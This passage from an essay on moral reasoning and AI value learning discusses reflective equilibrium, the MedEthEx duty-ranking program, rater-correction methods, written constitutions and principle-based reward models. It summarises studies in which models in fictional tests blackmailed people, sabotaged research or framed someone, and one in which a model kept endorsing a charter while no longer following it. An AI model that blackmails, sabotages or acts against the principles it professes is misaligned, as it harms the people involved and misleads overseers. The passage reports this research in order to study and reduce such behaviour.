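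McGrath also argues that the method isn't sufficient. Suppose someone's considered judgements include "We are morally required to occasionally kill randomly". They could bring all their other beliefs into line with this one and still not be justified in holding them.

Phillips accepts the first objection but suggests that reflective equilibrium is a standard for societies rather than individuals. A person can know that slavery is wrong by drawing on what others have worked out. In reply to the second objection, Phillips thinks a society can do no better than start from its considered judgements and reason carefully. If those judgements are badly wrong, the society is unlucky, but its members' beliefs may still be justified.

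This reply might help justify trusting ratings. If raters' views on deception come from a long public argument about medicine and honesty, a value model trained on their ratings may learn some of its conclusions. But we can't tell from a rating whether it came from such an argument or from habit. A society could also reason carefully from the assumption that some people are natural slaves. Its members might be justified in Phillips's sense, but that would give an outsider little reason to trust their verdicts on new cases.

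### Which judgements should give way?

Some philosophers think that when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, we should normally keep the principle. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that our judgements about cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups survive. He thought we might do better to start again from something close to self-evident axioms.

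Lerner and Leslie argue for the opposite default, using evidence about how people understand generalisations. People often accept the false claim "All ducks lay eggs", apparently because they confuse it with the true generic "Ducks lay eggs". In one experiment, four-year-olds saw pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, two of which lacked the curly hair of the other six. The children agreed that all gorps have curly hair in 51% of trials, but agreed that all *of these* gorps do in only 21%. So they could understand "all" and see the exceptions, yet many still accepted the false generalisation. Adults didn't make this mistake about the gorps, but Lerner and Leslie argue that they make similar ones in ethics, where "Lying is always wrong" may seem obvious only because "Lying is wrong" is true.

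If Lerner and Leslie are right, the fact that an exceptionless principle seems obvious is weak evidence for it. This may apply to "deception always counts against an action", which is just as universal. But their argument doesn't show that our judgements about cases are reliable, so Singer could still be right to suspect them. Lerner and Leslie also say that, unless we have independent reason to doubt our judgements about cases, we should favour the principle that accommodates more of them. Following this advice risks the overfitting Powers warns about. The advice is least useful for the doctor's lie, about which many people have no firm judgement.

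### Learning a ranking of duties

Ross thought we lack a principle that settles conflicts between prima facie duties. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used a program to look for one. They gave it cases on which ethicists agree and had it infer which duties take priority.

Their program MedEthEx (2006) deals with a single dilemma. A patient refuses a recommended treatment, and a health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. If trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores +2 for a fully autonomous refusal and +1 otherwise, there are two levels of autonomy. With three levels each of harm and benefit, that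 makes 18 cases.

The program needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest. The four below would be enough. Each number is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| Case | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal not fully autonomous, some harm, some benefit lost | −2 | +2 | +2 | Try again |
| Refusal not fully autonomous, no harm, great benefit lost | −2 | 0 | +4 | Try again |
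| Refusal not fully autonomous, no harm, some benefit lost | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |
| Refusal fully autonomous, great harm, great benefit lost | −3 | +4 | +4 | Accept |

The program starts from the most general rule, "always try again", which is wrong about the last two cases. It then adds minimum scores until the rule no longer covers them. A minimum of −2 on autonomy excludes the fourth case. A minimum of +1 on avoiding harm excludes the third, but it also excludes the second, where trying again is right. The program therefore adds an alternative set of minimums, −2 on autonomy and +3 on doing good. Under the resulting rule, the worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or sacrifice a great benefit.

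Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicine and will probably die without it. The differences are −2, +4 and +4. This combination isn't among the four training cases, but it meets both sets of minimums, so the worker should try again.

The Andersons later built a more general program, GenEth, which develops principles through a dialogue with ethicists. In the Andersons' test of these principles, ethicists agreed with the program's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%.

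These programs can go so far beyond their training cases because they rely on two strong assumptions: that doing better on a duty never counts against an option, which a holist would deny, and that no duty outside the program's list matters. MedEthEx can't evaluate the doctor's lie because honesty isn't on its list. We could add honesty, but we would then need a rated case in which it conflicts with sparing someone distress, and nobody has rated one.

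A different approach is to tell the program which reason it missed. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) simulated a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If the robot ignores someone drowning in the river, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue because someone was in the water. The program adds a rule linking that fact to an obligation, which it can apply whenever the fact recurs. If the robot can't meet two obligations at once, further feedback settles which comes first.

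One piece of such feedback can be more useful than many bare ratings because it identifies the feature that matters. The priorities are still only as good as the judge. Dargasz accepts that a robot might learn to push one person off the bridge to rescue another, and thinks this would arguably be sound moral reasoning. Many people would disagree and want a different judge.

### Correcting the raters

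In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a method for improving the judgements themselves. In their example, a surgeon wakes at 3 a.m. to learn that a kidney is available, and has a few minutes to choose a patient. The surgeon is groggy, can't review the charts and likes some patients more than others. They want a model that predicts how the surgeon would choose without these handicaps.

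The researchers first ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed, then check the revised list with new people. In early surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about whether criminal records and dependants should count.

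People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should have, so the next step is to present cases in which the features conflict. Respondents choose, for example, between a patient with more dependants and one who has waited longer. They can also choose to flip a coin, which suggests that they see no significant difference. There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n features between two patients so that each has some advantage. That is three ways for three features but over half a million for 20, so the researchers can ask about only a small selection. A learning program then fits a model to each person's choices.

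Finally, they correct the model for common sources of error:

- **Ignorance.** They give people different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. Here they follow Thurgood Marshall, a Supreme Court justice who thought Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.
- **Confusion.** They vary how many features people must consider at once. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine to consider, the weight may come from confusion.
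- **Bias.** They leave out features that people themselves regard as irrelevant, and check whether others, such as postcodes, are standing in for them.

We could use the same method to predict what better-informed raters would say about the doctor's lie, even if we never showed them the case.

Each correction has limits. Someone who weighs a feature differently when more features are present may be confused, or may be right that its importance depends on context. The method also relies on people to recognise their own biases. In a society where nearly everyone thought race should decide who gets a kidney, the survey would list race as relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the corrected judgements are evidence of what is right. They would leave the decision to the surgeon, who could treat a disagreement with the model as a reason to stop and think.

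### Using observation only for the facts

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object to treating people's preferences as a guide to ethics. They derive ethical tests by reasoning about what it is to act for a reason, and use observation only to find out whether an action passes. None of their moral premises comes from a survey, so they avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is".

Their generalisation test starts with the agent's reasons. Suppose the doctor's plan is "If a dying patient would find the truth distressing, and a false reassurance would comfort him, I will give him one." The plan fails unless the doctor can rationally believe that it would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. If all doctors lied in such cases, dying patients might learn to disregard good news, and the lie would comfort nobody. A survey of people's beliefs could help to establish whether patients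 would react this way. The philosophers also use tests of utility and respect for autonomy. For the autonomy test, we would need to know what plans the patient had made and whether the lie interfered with them.

We can apply these tests to an action that nobody has rated, and see which fact the verdict depends on. But the verdict also depends on how we state the doctor's reasons. If the plan covers only patients who have no family and no decisions left to make, there may be too few such lies for patients to notice, and the plan could pass. We need moral judgement, or a further principle, to decide which description to test. Someone who rejects the generalisation test will consider the factual answers irrelevant.

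### Written principles in AI training

AI developers now combine principles and cases on a much larger scale. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Axios (2026) reports in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* that an earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgement about situations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the new version is meant to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, explains its principles in detail and gives examples. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) explains that the Model Spec is so long that rereading it before every answer would take a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to train models to internalise such specifications.

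Other researchers give the principle to the reward model. In *RLBFF* (2025), the model takes a conversation and one principle, such as clarity, and outputs only whether the response satisfies it. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rank answers by whatever principle it is given. They wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training and tested the model on the other 50. It ranked pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a version trained and tested without principles.

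This is good evidence that a model can apply a principle it hasn't met before. However, the principles concerned the logic, content, structure, style and tone of a text, and it is easier to tell whether an answer avoids jargon than whether it respects someone's autonomy. Four language models produced the correct rankings after being given the principle, and people checked the results. Agreement with these rankings shows that the model followed the principle, but doesn't show that the principle was good. Given "comfort the patient above all", such a model might well rank the doctor's lie first.

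We could also try to extract the principles from people's ratings. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that would explain people's choices between pairs of answers, merges similar ones, and keeps those that best predict the choices. This turns thousands of unexplained ratings into a short list that people can read and criticise.

A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose the list is "be honest", "be kind" and "reassure people who are frightened". The first favours telling a dying patient the truth, and the other two may favour lying. If they do, giving each principle one vote favours lying. But if we follow the principle that has predicted people's choices most accurately, and that principle is honesty, we should tell the truth.

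Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same extracted principles in two ways, by counting votes and by giving a language model the whole list to apply. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Language models also differed in how they interpreted individual principles. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated judgements by the same model. Rewriting the principles for clarity raised agreement between the two methods to 78%.

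Clearer principles therefore help, but much of the verdict still depends on who applies them. A model can't reliably supply the missing guidance itself. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models' judgements barely improved when they used principles they had generated themselves. Principles helped more after the researchers kept only those that had led to correct answers, but we can't filter this way when we don't know the answer.

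### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples of good behaviour with and without reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every training set had 8,000 examples, so the difference wasn't due to the number of examples.

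The researchers then used examples much less like the test: conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The results depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

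These large differences support the idea that reasons help a model handle unfamiliar cases. But they don't isolate the effect of stating a principle, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The tests also measured whether a model avoids plainly wrong actions, which is easier than working out whether a kind lie is wrong.

A principle seems to have less effect without examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading ships to jobs. They first trained some models on documents about a charter for sharing work fairly, for example by favouring crews that had received fewer jobs that year, and others on documents about maximising profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the choice that best followed the charter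 was also the most profitable.

The examples fit both rules perfectly, so this is a practical version of Goodman's riddle. When the rules conflicted, the largest model's choices depended on its training documents. It followed the charter 90% of the time when trained with documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time when trained with documents about profit. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

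That reversal is understandable, because only the 164 examples, 2% of the total, contained any information about which rule to prefer. Still, relying on a written principle to settle untried cases is risky. A few careless ratings could override the principle, and we wouldn't find out by asking the model which rule it follows.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The charter documents raised the largest model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Both models fully learned the rules that the examples demonstrated. The gains shrank when the documents described the missing rules without demonstrating them. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and assigning ships is simpler than most ethical problems.

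Stories about good behaviour have also had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories of admirable AIs, reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model on fictional scenarios in which AIs chose well and explained why. The model did better on questions resembling the stories, but in more realistic conversations and tasks it did about as well as a model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. The two studies used different documents, models and later training, so we can't tell which difference explains the mixed results.

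Practice on cases can generalise too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover. So the best current evidence favours combining varied cases with the reasons that apply to them, rather than using either alone.

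Even then, it is hard to predict from a principle's wording what a model will learn. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on others. A model that acted on another value in 40% of conflicts before training and 70% afterwards would score 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%. These scores were almost unrelated to the similarity between the two values' written descriptions, with a correlation of only 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. Training a model on "compassion" might therefore change its honesty in ways that nobody could foresee by comparing the two definitions.

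### A written principle for the doctor

Suppose we give a value model the principle "Doctors must not tell patients anything about their illness that they believe to be false." Under this principle, the doctor's lie is wrong even if no rater has ever seen a lie to a dying patient. Our earlier ratings were consistent with a score of either +1 or −3 for the lie, so adding the principle is progress if the principle is true.

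We can also examine the principle in ways we can't examine a score. As with the nurse's principle, we can ask whether it should cover patients who don't want to know. We can check whether the doctor believed the treatment was failing. And if the model rates an honest doctor's conduct as wrong, we can see that it has misapplied the principle, even if we haven't settled whether the principle is right.

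The principle's wording can introduce errors that weren't in the ratings. As written, it permits a doctor to mislead the patient with carefully chosen truths. If we change "tell patients anything false" to "leave patients with any false belief", it may forbid a doctor to stay silent when the patient doesn't want to talk. The model can also misapply the principle, for instance by missing the scan result that makes "the treatment is working" a lie.

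Both kinds of error affect how likely the model's verdict is to be right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the principle gives the right verdict on a case like this, and an independent 85% chance that the model applies it correctly. The model's verdict is then right if both go well or if two mistakes cancel out, so its probability of being right is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. More ratings of cases where it is clear what the principle requires could raise the 85%. To raise the 90%, we would need better reasons to accept the principle, and a model's success in applying it doesn't provide them.
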